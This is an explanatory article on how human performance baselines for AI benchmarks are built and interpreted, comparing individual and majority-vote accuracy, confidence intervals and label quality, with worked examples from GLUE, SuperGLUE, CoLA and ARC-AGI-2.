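# Human performance baselines for AI benchmarks: majority votes, confidence intervals, and the effect of audio and video

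## What a human baseline measures

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with known answers that researchers use to measure what an AI system can do. An *item* is a single task that earns one score, such as a question, a video clip or a pair of sentences. Each item has a *reference answer*, the response that counts as correct, which may be a recorded fact or a label that people agreed on. The simplest score is the share of items on which the system's response matches the reference answer. A *human baseline* is the score of a stated group of people on the same benchmark under stated conditions, which authors report beside the models' scores. *Raters* (also called annotators or participants) are the people who answer items for the baseline, and a *panel* is the group of raters who answer under one condition.

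Researchers test people on benchmarks to help interpret models' scores. A score of 80% may be excellent or poor, depending on how hard the questions are. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, writes that a model's score usually has no inherent meaning and makes sense mainly beside other scores. Human scores provide one such comparison and show roughly how much room for improvement is left. Nangia and Bowman (2019), in *Human vs. Muppet*, collected human scores for this second reason on GLUE, a set of nine English language-understanding tasks on which models were then improving very fast.

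For the comparison to be fair, people and models have to take the same test. *MindTopo* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning about topological space, gave raters and models the same images and answer format and scored both with the same program. It later added a harder level that no rater has attempted, so it compares people with models on the easy level only.

Benchmarks are often too long for people to finish, so people answer only a sample. Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, object that on almost all tasks of SuperGLUE, the successor to GLUE, people answered a small subset while the systems answered everything. If the subset is easy, people look better than they are. *AGORA* (2026), a benchmark of questions about workplace documents, addresses this by also scoring the models on the 40 questions that people answered.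 Those questions were sampled so that each model's accuracy on them stayed close to its accuracy on the full benchmark.

A human baseline also depends on the form of the material. A model that reads a transcript and a person who hears the recording are taking different tests. Text, audio, silent video and video with sound are each a *modality condition*, and researchers sometimes want to study the condition itself. In *PACS*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2022) gave ten people questions about pairs of filmed objects, half of them with sound and half without.

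### Three things a baseline can tell

Authors use the phrase "human performance" for at least three different quantities.

A human baseline can measure how well a typical person does, using *individual accuracy*, the average share of items that a single rater gets right. *PsycheMME* (2026), a benchmark of social understanding in videos, reports a number of this kind. Five people separately answered the same 300 questions, and the reported score pools all 1,500 answers without any vote. The pooled score equals the average of the five personal scores because everyone answered the same number of questions. If one person had answered far more than the others, that person's accuracy would have had more weight in the pooled score.

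A human baseline can also measure how well a group does when its answers are combined. *Majority-vote accuracy* is the share of items on which the answer most raters chose matches the reference answer. In *OmniSpatial* (2025), a test of spatial reasoning for models that take images, three graduate students from a pool of six answered each item, and their most common answer counted as the group's. *OmniSpatial* describes the result as an upper bound on human performance, which is too strong. A vote among three students can only estimate the *human ceiling*, the highest score people could reach on the items as presented, and a larger or more expert panel might do better. Nangia and Bowman, who also used votes, more cautiously call their figure a conservative estimate.

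A baseline can also show that people can answer the items at all. AGORA's raters were graduate researchers without professional certification, and the paper concludes from their success that the questions require careful searching and arithmetic but no specialist knowledge. For the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, two people had to solve each task in at most two attempts, according to the announcement quoted in the forum post *arc agi 2 human baseline surpassed*. This rule ensures that the tasks can be solved, but it doesn't measure a typical person's score, since most people could still fail most tasks.

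### A worked example

Suppose three raters, A, B and C, each answer five yes/no items. Wrong answers are in bold.

| Item | Reference answer | A | B | C | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | **no** | yes | yes | yes (2 to 1) |
| 2 | no | **yes** | no | no | no (2 to 1) |
| 3 | yes | yes | **no** | yes | yes (2 to 1) |
| 4 | no | no | no | **yes** | no (2 to 1) |
| 5 | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes (3 to 0) |
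| Score | | 3/5 = 60% | 4/5 = 80% | 4/5 = 80% | 5/5 = 100% |

Individual accuracy is the average of the three raters' scores, (60 + 80 + 80) / 3, or about 73%. Overall, 11 of the 15 answers are right, which gives the same figure. The majority vote is right on all five items, although no rater got more than four. A is wrong on items 1 and 2, B on item 3, and C on item 4, but each time the other two raters outvote the one who is wrong. All three are right on item 5.

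Voting helped here because no two people missed the same item. If B had missed item 1 instead of item 3, and C had missed item 2 instead of item 4, the personal scores would still be 60%, 80% and 80%, and individual accuracy would still be 73%. But A and B would outvote C with a wrong answer on item 1, and A and C would outvote B with a wrong answer on item 2. The majority would be right only on items 3, 4 and 5, for a score of 60%. The same three personal scores can therefore produce a majority score of 100% or 60%, so nobody can calculate one kind of baseline from the other without the individual answers. Declerck and colleagues ask benchmark authors to release those answers for a similar reason, so that anyone can recompute the human score by another method.

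The choice between the typical rater and the majority vote can reverse the result of a comparison with a model. A model that gets four of the five items right (80%) beats the typical rater in both versions of the example, but it loses to the majority in the original table and beats it in the altered one. Comparing a vote of several people with a single answer from a model is also lopsided. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for evaluations of chemical and biological capabilities, developers should justify their summary measure for human performance if it is neither the mean nor the measure they use for the model.

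In both versions at least one rater is right on every item, so all five items are solvable by the loosest possible rule. With yes/no items, that is weak evidence. If three people answer by flipping coins, all three are wrong on one item in eight on average (½ × ½ × ½), so at least one is right on 87.5% of items. Passing a solvability rule is stronger evidence when a lucky guess is unlikely or when the rule requires several correct answers.

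None of these numbers shows whether a model works the way people do. In the table, B and C both score 80% but miss different items, and a model could score 80% by missing item 5, which every person got right. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* (Ying, Collins and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes *human-level* performance, which matches people's accuracy, from *human-like* performance, which shows a similar pattern of errors and doubts. A baseline with only one accuracy figure can be used to assess human-level performance but not human-like performance.

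### Which items, and which people

Every human score comes from a sample of the items that could have been in the benchmark and a sample of the people who could have answered them. A different sample of either would have given a somewhat different score. Authors express this uncertainty with a *confidence interval*, a range computed so that, over repeated samples, it contains the true value a stated share of the time, such as 95%. Whoever computes the interval has to decide whether the items, the people, or both vary from sample to sample.

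The toy table shows how far apart the answers can be. The majority was right on all five items, so resampling the items, which leaves some out and counts others more than once, always gives 100% and an interval of zero width. But if the recruiter had found a second person who answers exactly as A does instead of C, those two would always outvote B. The majority vote would then repeat A's mistakes on items 1 and 2, and the panel would score 60%, which is outside that interval.

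Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) write in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* that nearly all statistical tests and confidence intervals in AI evaluation measure only variation in the inputs and leave out variation in the responses, whether from a model or a person. They add that survey research and educational testing do the opposite, reporting variation among respondents and ignoring variation among questions. OmniSpatial follows the AI practice and computes its intervals for human accuracy by resampling questions. Such an interval estimates how the same six students would do on other questions of the same sort, but not how six other students would do, and adding more questions would not change that.

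Whether the choice of questions matters depends on the claim. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes accuracy on the exact questions in a benchmark from accuracy on the wider universe of similar questions. The second needs a wider interval because the choice of questions adds uncertainty, as NIST's announcement of the work, *New Report*, explains. The paper is about models, but the distinction also applies to people. When raters have answered only a sample of the benchmark, however, the choice of questions matters even for a claim about that benchmark alone.

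The results of a study of a new scanner depend on which patients it includes and which doctors read the images, so radiologists have dealt with both kinds of sampling for decades. Hillis and Schartz (2018), in *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies*, describe three analyses. The first treats both readers and cases as samples, so its conclusions extend to similar readers and similar cases. The second keeps the readers fixed, so its conclusions extend to new cases read by the same doctors. The third keeps the cases fixed, so its conclusions extend to new readers of the same images. They recommend at least four readers, preferably more, for conclusions about both populations, and complain that authors too often don't say which populations they mean. A typical confidence interval around a human baseline is of the second kind, because it treats the people tested as fixed, but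 papers usually don't say so.

Whether observers are treated as fixed or as a sample can change a finding. *Evaluation of deep‐learning image reconstruction for chest CT examinations* used five observers to judge image quality and, because five is few, treated them as fixed in the main analysis. When the analysis was rerun with the observers as a sample, the intervals widened and some differences were no longer statistically significant.

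Collecting many answers from each person only partly makes up for having few people. A rater who misunderstands the instructions misunderstands them on every item, so 300 answers from that person provide much less evidence than 300 independent answers. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) supports this with simulated comparisons of models. When the analysis accounted for each rater's behaviour across items, the statistical evidence for a given difference between models was weaker, and establishing that difference took more answers.

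### Raters and the people who write the answers

People usually do two jobs in a benchmark. Annotators create or check the reference answers, and raters then answer the items to measure human performance. Papers use "annotator" for both jobs, so readers can easily miss when the same people, or the same sort of people, did both.

In the altered example, the majority was wrong on items 1 and 2. If nobody knows the true answers and the benchmark uses the majority's answers as the reference, the majority scores 100% by construction. A, the weakest of the three with 60%, sided with the majority every time and so also rises to 100%, while B and C stay at 80%. The scores now measure agreement with the group rather than correctness.

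Few human baselines are completely circular, but some come close. For SQuAD 1.1, a reading-comprehension benchmark, researchers collected at least three answers to each question from crowdworkers, took one as the "human prediction" and scored it against the rest, as Declerck and colleagues recount. The score therefore reflects agreement among crowdworkers. Declerck and colleagues think it probably underestimates human performance, since a good answer loses credit when the other workers happened to choose differently.

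Hiring new raters of the same kind removes the direct overlap, but the new raters can still share the labelers' errors. If crowdworkers tend to misread a certain sort of question, those who label it and those who answer it will make the same mistake, and the mistake will count as correct. Filtering also raises agreement. Yu and colleagues kept an item only if everyone who had answered it during construction agreed, then tested their ten raters on the remaining items. This is a sensible way to remove ambiguous questions, but some of the raters' later agreement with the reference answers resulted from the filtering.

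Raters who differ from the annotators create the opposite problem, because a low score may mean that they lack a skill or that they understand the label differently. Ying and colleagues asked 117 people to judge items from nine existing benchmarks and counted a response as accurate when it agreed with the benchmark's label. One benchmark labels the remark "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art" unsupportive, but participants on average rated it moderately supportive. Counting that as human error makes sense only if there is reason to trust the label over the participants' ratings.

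*G4 & the balanced metric family* describes a common arrangement for medical reader studies, in which independent expert clinicians set the reference standard and are not among the readers being tested. AGORA separated the two roles question by question, so no rater answered a question they had helped create. After the test, the raters went through all 40 questions again with the reference reasoning and confirmed every reference answer, including those to questions they had got wrong.

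## GLUE and SuperGLUE: the majority vote of five crowdworkers

Several of GLUE's nine tasks already had a human score in 2019, but different teams had collected those scores in different ways. Nangia and Bowman used one procedure for all nine. They hired crowdworkers, people who do small paid jobs online, and gave them brief instructions and 20 practice examples for each task. Workers who got fewer than 65% of the practice examples right could not continue. Nangia and Bowman deliberately kept this threshold low because workers could press a button to see the correct labels and then change their answers, so a high practice score proved little.

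The test used 500 random items per task, except for WNLI, a small set of pronoun puzzles, for which it used 145 of the 147 available. Five workers labeled each item, and the label most of them chose became the human answer.

Five votes can't tie between two labels, but MultiNLI has three (one sentence implies another, contradicts it, or does neither), so its votes can split 2–2–1. About 2% of items split this way. Nangia and Bowman gave each of these items whichever tied label was more common in the development set, a separate batch of labeled examples. The workers never saw that statistic, but using it can change the score by about two points at most. On STS-B, where workers rated how similar two sentences are, the human answer was the average of the five ratings.

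People averaged 87.1 across the nine tasks. BERT, a language model Google had released the year before, averaged 80.5. BigBird, a BERT variant that then led the GLUE leaderboard, averaged 83.9. The table compares people with BERT, first on all items and then on those where all five workers agreed.

| Task | Question | People | BERT | People, unanimous items | BERT, unanimous items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
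| CoLA | Is the sentence acceptable English? | 66.4 | 60.5 | 83.6 | 69.2 |
| SST-2 | Is the sentiment positive or negative? | 97.8 | 94.9 | 100.0 | 97.5 |
| MRPC | Do two sentences mean the same? | 80.8 | 85.4 | 90.2 | 88.9 |
| STS-B | How similar are two sentences? | 92.7 | 87.6 | 98.9 | 95.8 |
| QQP | Do two questions ask the same thing? | 80.4 | 89.3 | 89.4 | 92.5 |
| MultiNLI | Does one sentence imply or contradict another? | 92.0 | 86.7 | 98.5 | 96.4 |
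| QNLI | Does the sentence answer the question? | 91.2 | 92.7 | 95.1 | 93.6 |
| RTE | Does one text imply another? | 93.6 | 70.1 | 97.4 | 73.0 |
| WNLI | What does the pronoun refer to? | 95.9 | 65.1 | 97.5 | 59.3 |
| Average | | 87.1 | 80.5 | 93.7 | 83.5 |

Most of these scores are accuracies, but those for CoLA and STS-B are correlations multiplied by 100. Some tasks also have a second score, which the averages include but the table omits. An average of 87.1 therefore doesn't mean that people got 87.1% of the items right.

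### Items on which all five workers agreed

The human score on QQP looks too low. Most English speakers can tell whether two questions ask the same thing, yet the workers' vote matched only 80.4% of the labels. Nangia and Bowman suspected that their instructions to the workers were at fault. They had no access to the material behind the dataset and could not find a short rule that fitted its labels. In the sample they print, a question about knowing whether you're in love is labeled as equivalent to one about telling love from attraction, but two questions about charging power banks of different sizes are labeled as different. BERT could pick up such conventions from the 364,000 labeled pairs it had trained on, while the workers had seen 20.

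To check this, Nangia and Bowman looked only at items on which all five workers agreed. This removes items that the instructions don't settle and items that are hard even for someone who understands the task. BERT isn't given the instructions, so its score should rise only because the hard items are gone. If human scores rise much more than BERT's, unclear instructions are a likely reason.

People gained more than BERT did. On MRPC, their score rose by 9.4 points and BERT's by 3.5, which put people ahead. On QQP, people gained 9.0 points and BERT gained 3.2. Across all nine tasks, the human lead over BERT grew from 6.6 points to 10.2.

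But this check favors people. A split vote is a sign that people found an item difficult, so dropping the split items would probably raise the human score more than BERT's even if the instructions were perfect. A more balanced check would also compare people and BERT on items where several separately trained copies of BERT agree.

When all five workers gave the same answer to a QQP item, the label contradicted them 10.6% of the time. If the workers had made mistakes independently and each had been right 80% of the time, only about 1 in 1,000 of their unanimous answers would have been wrong. The workers evidently shared an interpretation of the task that doesn't match the labels, so hiring more of them would not have fixed the disagreement.

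### SuperGLUE

By early July 2019, about six weeks after Nangia and Bowman's comparison, a new model had scored 88.4 on GLUE and passed the human average. *SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019) replaced the benchmark with eight harder tasks, on which people averaged 89.8 and the best BERT-based system averaged 71.5.

SuperGLUE takes its human scores for four of the tasks from earlier papers. For the other tasks, the scores come from the majority vote of five crowdworkers on each of 100 sampled test items per task, or on the full test set of 146 for the Winograd Schema Challenge. Workers practiced on up to 30 examples, and only those who scored at or above the median could continue. This filter is stricter than GLUE's because it excludes up to half of the applicants, however well they do.

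The 89.8 also depends on how Wang and colleagues chose the tasks. They tested candidate tasks on both people and BERT, and dropped those where BERT won or came close. They left out PAWS-Wiki, a paraphrase task, because BERT scored 91.9% and people 84%. This selection makes sense for a benchmark meant to leave models room to improve, but it also created part of the human lead at launch. That lead therefore doesn't measure how far people were ahead in language understanding generally.

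Models passed both baselines long ago. By 2023, the human baseline ranked 23rd on the GLUE leaderboard and 8th on the SuperGLUE leaderboard, according to Declerck and colleagues.

### How much a vote of five adds

Suppose that every rater has the same probability p of answering an item correctly, and that raters make their mistakes independently. A vote of five is right when three, four or five of them are right. The probability that exactly k of the five are right is C(5,k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(5 − k), where C(5,k) is the number of ways to pick those k people: 10 ways for three, 5 for four and 1 for all five. Adding the three cases gives

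P(majority is right) = 10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

At p = 0.8 the terms are 0.2048, 0.4096 and 0.3277, which add up to 0.942, so a majority vote of five people who are each right 80% of the time scores 94.2%. At p = 0.6 the vote scores 68.3%. Voting changes nothing at p = 0.5 and lowers accuracy below that. At p = 0.2 the majority is right only 5.8% of the time.

The formula also works for three answer options, except when there is a tie, because five votes either give one option at least three votes or split 2–2–1. With four or more options, an answer can win with only two votes.

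Condorcet proved the general result in 1785. If voters are independent and each has the same probability of being right, above one half, the accuracy of their majority vote rises toward 100% as the group grows. Taken literally, this would mean a researcher could raise almost any human baseline toward 100% by hiring more people.

### When some items are harder than others

That conclusion depends on all items being equally hard. Suppose instead that raters have an 85% chance of being right on 90% of the items and a 20% chance on the other 10%, perhaps because those items are misleading. Individual accuracy is 0.9 × 0.85 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 78.5%. A majority vote of five is right on 97.3% of the easier items and 5.8% of the harder ones, or 88.2% overall. The table compares this test with one where raters have a 78.5% chance of being right on every item.

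| Raters per item | All items equally hard | 90% easier, 10% harder |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78.5% | 78.5% |
| 3 | 88.1% | 85.6% |
| 5 | 93.0% | 88.2% |
| 11 | 98.3% | 89.9% |
| Very many | 100% | 90.0% |

On the mixed test the score levels off at 90%. A large vote gets an item right if most people get it right, and here that is true of only nine items in ten. (Strictly, panels of around 20 slip just past the limit. With 21 raters the score is 90.003%, because luck still rescues a few of the harder items while almost none of the easier ones go wrong. Larger panels then fall back toward 90%.)

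Dietrich and Spiekermann (2021), in *Jury Theorems*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describe the same limit in general terms. Voters who never speak to each other can still make the same mistakes, because they share evidence, concepts and working conditions. Benchmark raters all read the same instructions and items, so wording that misleads one will probably mislead others. Dietrich and Spiekermann conclude that the majority of a very large group is right in the cases where circumstances favor the truth, and in half of those where circumstances favor neither side. On a benchmark, the majority's score would therefore be the share of items that most people get right, plus half the share on which people are evenly divided.

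Real data can be even further from the equal-difficulty formula than this example. *Neural Network Acceptability Judgments* (Warstadt, Singh and Bowman, 2018) introduced CoLA, a collection of sentences from linguistics publications that later became one of the GLUE tasks. For the paper, five linguistics PhD students judged 200 of the sentences. The students matched the published labels 86.1% of the time on average, and their majority vote matched 87% of the time, compared with the 97.8% that the formula predicts for the vote.

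The students' agreement with each other explains the shortfall. On average, each student sided with the panel's majority on 93% of the sentences, more often than with the labels. These three figures imply that each student matched the label about 95% of the time on the 174 sentences where the majority did, but only about 23% of the time on the other 26. The 200 sentences are therefore much like the mixed test above, with about 13% in the hard group.

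Warstadt and colleagues attribute one or two of the 13 points to errors in converting old PDFs to text, and the rest to missing context or to differences in dialect between the students and the linguists who wrote the examples. The students may not have made real mistakes on those sentences.

A majority vote can also reach 100% because the sentences it got wrong were removed from the data. *JCoLA* (2023), a Japanese counterpart of CoLA, reports 75.9% for individuals and 79.5% for the vote on one part of its data, and 85.4% and 100% on another. From the second part, *JCoLA* removed every sentence on which the vote disagreed with the label, 380 out of 1,751. Before the removal, the vote matched the label on 78.3% of the sentences.

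### Objections to the baselines

Declerck and colleagues argue that the leaderboards do not justify calling any model superhuman. They object that people answered only part of most test sets. Only three of the ten SuperGLUE tasks, counting two diagnostic sets, have human answers for the whole test set. The problem is worst in BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages, where people answered 100 of 3,245 test questions.

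Where the items were a random sample, this favors neither humans nor systems on average, but it makes the human score imprecise. The human score on BoolQ is 89.0%, based on 100 questions. With the panel treated as fixed, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 83% to 95%. The best system in Declerck and colleagues' comparison scored 92.4%, so 100 questions are too few to show whether the humans or the system are better.

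They also object that the human scores were calculated in different ways. Most measure the accuracy of a majority vote, but the score on WiC, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, is an average of individual scores. SuperGLUE's human average of 89.8 therefore combines a typical person's accuracy on WiC with a group's accuracy on other tasks.

Correcting for this with the formula would raise WiC's 80% to 94.2%, but a small experiment by Declerck and colleagues is a reason not to. They gave six WiC items to 25 people at a language technology conference in Copenhagen. The majority matched the label on three of the six items (50%), and 78 of the 149 individual answers matched it (52%), so majority voting brought no improvement even with about 25 votes per item. All three items that the majority missed are also on the researchers' own list of faulty or ambiguous WiC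 items. The six items aren't a random sample and can't be used to estimate accuracy on WiC as a whole, but they show that a large panel can't make up for a doubtful label.

Pay also varied, from $3.60 an hour for ReCoRD, a reading-comprehension task, to $23.75 for the tasks that Wang and colleagues ran themselves. The pay rate for MultiRC, another reading task, wasn't stated. Declerck and colleagues suggest that low pay may explain some of the weak human scores, but the tasks also differ in difficulty, instructions and label quality, and nobody ran the same task at two rates of pay. Declerck and colleagues also describe MultiRC's human score of 81.8 as an 18.2% error rate. The score is an F1, which combines the share of chosen answers that are correct with the share of correct answers that were chosen, so subtracting it from 100 doesn't give an error rate.

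Their strongest objection is that some of the reference answers are wrong. One BoolQ passage says shower gel is an acceptable substitute for shampoo, but according to the label, it is bad to wash your hair with it. In one MultiRC question, "Mass of the object" is marked correct and "The object's mass" is marked incorrect. Such labels hurt careful panels the most, because if all five workers read the passage correctly, their vote is certain to be marked wrong, whereas a careless worker might match the label by luck.

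Models trained on similar labels have an advantage here. In CommitmentBank, another SuperGLUE task, Declerck and colleagues noticed that a statement is usually labeled false when the speaker introduces it with "I don't think". Logically, not thinking that something is true leaves open whether it is. A model can learn the pattern from the training examples, while a person who reasons logically may be marked wrong. Ying and colleagues found disagreements between people and published labels, which suggests that benchmarks other than SuperGLUE also have doubtful reference answers.

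Declerck and colleagues say that without a properly run comparison, there is no support for claiming that either people or the systems are better. Similar faults have persisted. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) cites a 2025 review that found small convenience samples, different test sets for people and models, and missing uncertainty estimates across human baselines.

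### Five people against one model answer

GLUE compares the majority vote of five people with a single answer from each model. It is hard to tell whether this reversed any result, because a typical worker's accuracy is hard to infer from the vote alone. With two labels and five raters, at least three people are right when the vote is right, and at most two are right when it is wrong. The vote's 93.6% accuracy on RTE is therefore consistent with an average individual accuracy anywhere from 56% to 96%. Individual accuracy would be about 79% if all the items were equally hard, and much closer to 93.6% if the workers' errors overlapped heavily. BigBird scored 85.1%, so it may already have been more accurate than a typical worker.

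The obvious remedy is to take a majority vote across several training runs of the model too. *Linguistic Analysis of Pretrained Sentence Encoders with Acceptability Judgments* (2019) makes this possible for CoLA, using the five PhD students' results and repeated training runs of BERT. The scores are Matthews correlations, which are 1 for perfect agreement with the labels and about 0 for answers unrelated to them.

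| Rule | People | BERT | Human lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average individual or run | 0.697 | 0.582 | 0.115 |
| Best individual or run | 0.726 | 0.622 | 0.104 |
| Majority vote | 0.761 | 0.601 | 0.160 |

The students outscore BERT under every rule. Comparing the students' vote with an average BERT run, as a GLUE-style comparison would, widens their lead to 0.179. However, Warstadt and colleagues, who collected the answers, report 0.713 for the students' vote, not 0.761. With that figure, the students' lead under voting is 0.112, almost the same as without voting, so it is unclear whether voting helped them more than it helped BERT.

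Voting corrects only errors that the voters don't share, and copies of one model, or models trained on similar data, tend to share many. In *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* (2026), a study of image labeling, models agreed unanimously on 83.5% of test images and human annotators on 35.7%. The gap partly depends on how many models and people took part, because unanimity becomes rarer as a panel grows.

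Results from text labeling are mixed. *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026), which covers harmful social media posts about US elections, found that a vote of five language models agreed slightly less with crowdworkers' majority labels. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that voting among either the models or the people raised agreement between the two. If that result holds, letting only one side vote gives that side an advantage.

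In *Assessing the Reliability and Validity of GPT-4 in Annotating Emotion Appraisal Ratings* (Ruder, Uusberg and Sirts, 2025), the rule for combining answers appears to determine whether GPT-4 or human readers are more accurate. The data contain 1,200 descriptions of emotional events, each rated by the person who lived through it on 21 scales from 1 to 5, such as how sudden or pleasant the event was. Five readers guessed those ratings for each event, and so did OpenAI's GPT-4. A single GPT-4 answer had a typical error of 1.45 points, compared with 1.57 for a single reader. After a vote of five on each side, the readers were more accurate, with an error of 0.99 compared with GPT-4's 1.12.

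The evidence for the reversal is weaker than it appears. For the voting test, Ruder and colleagues added a question about confidence to GPT-4's prompt. With that prompt, GPT-4's single answers had an average error of 1.61, so the readers were slightly ahead before any voting. GPT-4's improvement from voting is also surprisingly large. In an earlier check with the original prompt, its repeated answers differed from each other by only 0.61 points. Averaging five answers that similar would reduce an error of 1.61 to about 1.56, so it is hard to see how a vote could reduce it to 1.12.

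Their study also shows how common ties become on a five-point scale. On average, 22% of the readers' votes needed a tiebreak, compared with 9% of GPT-4's. Ruder and colleagues initially broke ties by taking the first of the five answers. When they used the raters' stated confidence instead, the readers' error rose from 0.99 to 1.06. On such scales, the tiebreak rule can matter much more than it did in GLUE.

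The fair comparison depends on the question. To find out whether a model does better than a typical person, one should compare the average individual with the average single run. Comparing two groups requires a vote on both sides. Nangia and Bowman wanted to find out how much room GLUE left for better models, and comparing a human vote with a single model answer is reasonable for that purpose. But readers can mistake the human score for an ordinary person's when a leaderboard labels it "human performance." *STREAM (ChemBio)* asks developers to report any important differences between the human test and the model's, which would at least make the mismatch visible.

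GLUE's workers also saw far fewer examples than BERT, which was a larger mismatch than voting. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) recommends that people and systems get the same instructions, examples, answer format and tools. GLUE's workers had 20 examples per task, while BERT had thousands on most tasks. Nangia and Bowman tested the effect of this gap by training BERT on less data. The workers scored 80.4% on QQP, nine points below BERT with its full training data. BERT scored 82.2% with 5,000 examples and 77.8% with 1,000, which is still 50 times as many as the workers saw.

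### The vote as an estimate of the ceiling

Warstadt and colleagues call the students' vote "a rough upper bound on human performance". This is a reasonable use of it, because a single rater loses points through slips and lapses of attention that don't reflect ability, and voting removes most of those errors. In the mixed test above, a model that scored 79% would match the typical rater but still fall more than 10 points short of the majority vote, a gap that individual accuracy alone wouldn't show.

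The vote can be too low as an upper bound, though. Five raters score slightly below the limit that a very large panel would reach (88.2% against 90% in the example). A majority can also outvote someone who knows better, and a specialist who understood the harder items could score well above 90%. ARC-AGI-2 counts a task as solvable if two people solve it, a rule that would give credit for such items. In CoLA, the best single student scored 0.726, which is better than the vote if the vote's original figure of 0.713 is correct.

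The baseline also depends on who is on the panel. GLUE's crowdworkers scored 66.4 on CoLA by majority vote, 4.9 points below the PhD students' original figure. Nangia and Bowman attribute the gap to a difference in expertise, which is one of their reasons for calling the baseline conservative. The two groups were also asked different questions. The students judged whether sentences were acceptable, while the crowdworkers judged whether the speaker was a native English speaker.

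A model that scores above the majority vote has matched the labels on some items where most of the five workers did not. It may be more accurate than the workers on those items, or it may have learned the labelers' habits. The QQP results suggest the latter. Even on the items where all five workers agreed, BERT matched 92.5% of the labels and the workers matched 89.4%. A 2018 model is unlikely to have understood everyday questions better than five people who all read them the same way, so BERT had probably learned from its 364,000 training examples which pairs the dataset counts as duplicates.

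## ARC-AGI-2 and Humanity's First Exam: tests built around what people can solve

SuperGLUE used human scores to help choose whole tasks, while ARC-AGI-2 used them to choose individual puzzles, based on whether people had solved them. The nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. Each puzzle typically shows two to five pairs of colored grids, and in every pair the same unstated rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In one puzzle, this means cropping the picture to a framed area, resizing the colored shapes and fitting each one into a hole of the same shape. The puzzles require no language or specialist knowledge.

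In *ARC-AGI-2*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) tested candidate puzzles on 407 people between November 2024 and May 2025. Participants worked alone at computers in a conference room. Each session lasted 90 minutes and paid $115 to $150, plus $5 for each puzzle solved. Participants also reported their occupation and their experience with programming, mathematics and puzzles, but none of these factors was clearly related to performance.

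A puzzle stayed in ARC-AGI-2 only if at least two people solved it within two attempts. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Technical Report* says that about nine or ten people tried each puzzle on average, while Chollet and colleagues give a range of 2 to 10. A puzzle solved by two of ten people therefore met the same requirement as one solved by two of two, though it was probably harder.

The rule that two people had to solve each puzzle was also looser than it sounds. About a third of the candidate puzzles had more than one test grid, and these passed if two people each solved at least one grid, even if nobody solved them all. Chollet and colleagues add that two outside testers completed every puzzle in the three evaluation sets, which hold 120 puzzles each, so all of these puzzles may meet the stricter standard of two people solving every grid. The researchers did not fully test the separate training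 set on people.

### Three baselines from the same people

Suppose nine people try a puzzle, and each independently has a 0.3 probability of solving it. The probability that nobody solves it is 0.7⁹, or 0.040, and the probability that exactly one person does is 9 × 0.3 × 0.7⁸, or 0.156, so the probability that at least two do is 0.804. The probability that at least five do, from the binomial formula used for GLUE's majority votes, is 0.099.

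On a benchmark made of such puzzles, the same nine people would score 30% by individual accuracy, about 10% if a majority has to solve each puzzle, and about 80% under the at-least-two rule. The table gives the results for other levels of difficulty.

| Individual accuracy | At least five of nine solve it | At least two of nine solve it |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1% | 22.5% |
| 30% | 9.9% | 80.4% |
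| 50% | 50.0% | 98.0% |
| 70% | 90.1% | 99.96% |

An actual vote on grids would score higher than the middle column shows, because people who fail a puzzle can draw many different wrong grids, so the correct one could win with only two or three votes. If no two people made the same mistake, the most common answer would be right whenever at least two people were right.

The result also depends heavily on how many people try each puzzle. If each person has a 30% chance of solving a puzzle, it passes the at-least-two rule 9% of the time with two testers, 80% with nine and 99% with twenty. With enough testers, almost any puzzle that people had some chance of solving would pass.

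ARC Prize reports 100% because it removed the evaluation puzzles that failed the rule, much as *JCoLA* removed the sentences on which its majority vote was wrong. The filter slightly inflates the average score of the people whose answers were used for it. In the example, the puzzles that pass have an average of 3.2 solvers out of nine, or 35%, but new people would solve only 30% of them. This bias nearly disappears for easier puzzles, falling to about 0.2 points at an individual accuracy of 60%.

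### The average person's score

The average participant attempted about 33 test grids, so the 100% combines many people's successes on different puzzles. As a measure of individual performance, Chollet and colleagues report that people solved 8,277 of 13,405 attempted test grids, or 62%, including grids from puzzles that were not in the final benchmark. After describing the selection, they also report averages of 66% of attempted test grids and 75% when the results are aggregated by puzzle. Weighting each puzzle equally can produce a gap like this. Suppose two people try one puzzle and both solve it, while ten people try another and four solve it. Six of the 12 attempts succeed, or 50%, but the average of the two puzzles' success rates, 100% and 40%, is 70%.

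These averages probably understate what people could do if they took their time. Chollet and colleagues treat any view of a puzzle longer than five seconds as an attempt, so someone who looked for ten seconds and moved on counts as having failed. Participants earned $5 for each puzzle they solved and had only 90 minutes, which encouraged them to skip the hard ones.

However, people may have done worse on the "semi-private" evaluation set, which matters most for comparisons with models because ARC Prize uses it to test commercial ones. A critic in an online forum estimated from a chart in the paper that an average of about 4.8 people solved each puzzle. With nine or ten testers per puzzle, that is an average success rate of 48% to 53%.

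Reports of the launch mixed up the average human score with the share of tasks that people could solve. eWeek's *New AI Benchmark ARC-AGI-2 'Significantly Raises the Bar for AI'* reported an average of 60% for the human panel, at a cost of $17 per task. Weights & Biases' *Arc Prize unveils ARC-AGI-2* gave the same cost but reported that human panels score near 100%. Epoch AI's *ARC-AGI-2* reports separately that at least two people solved every evaluation task and that the average human score was 60%.

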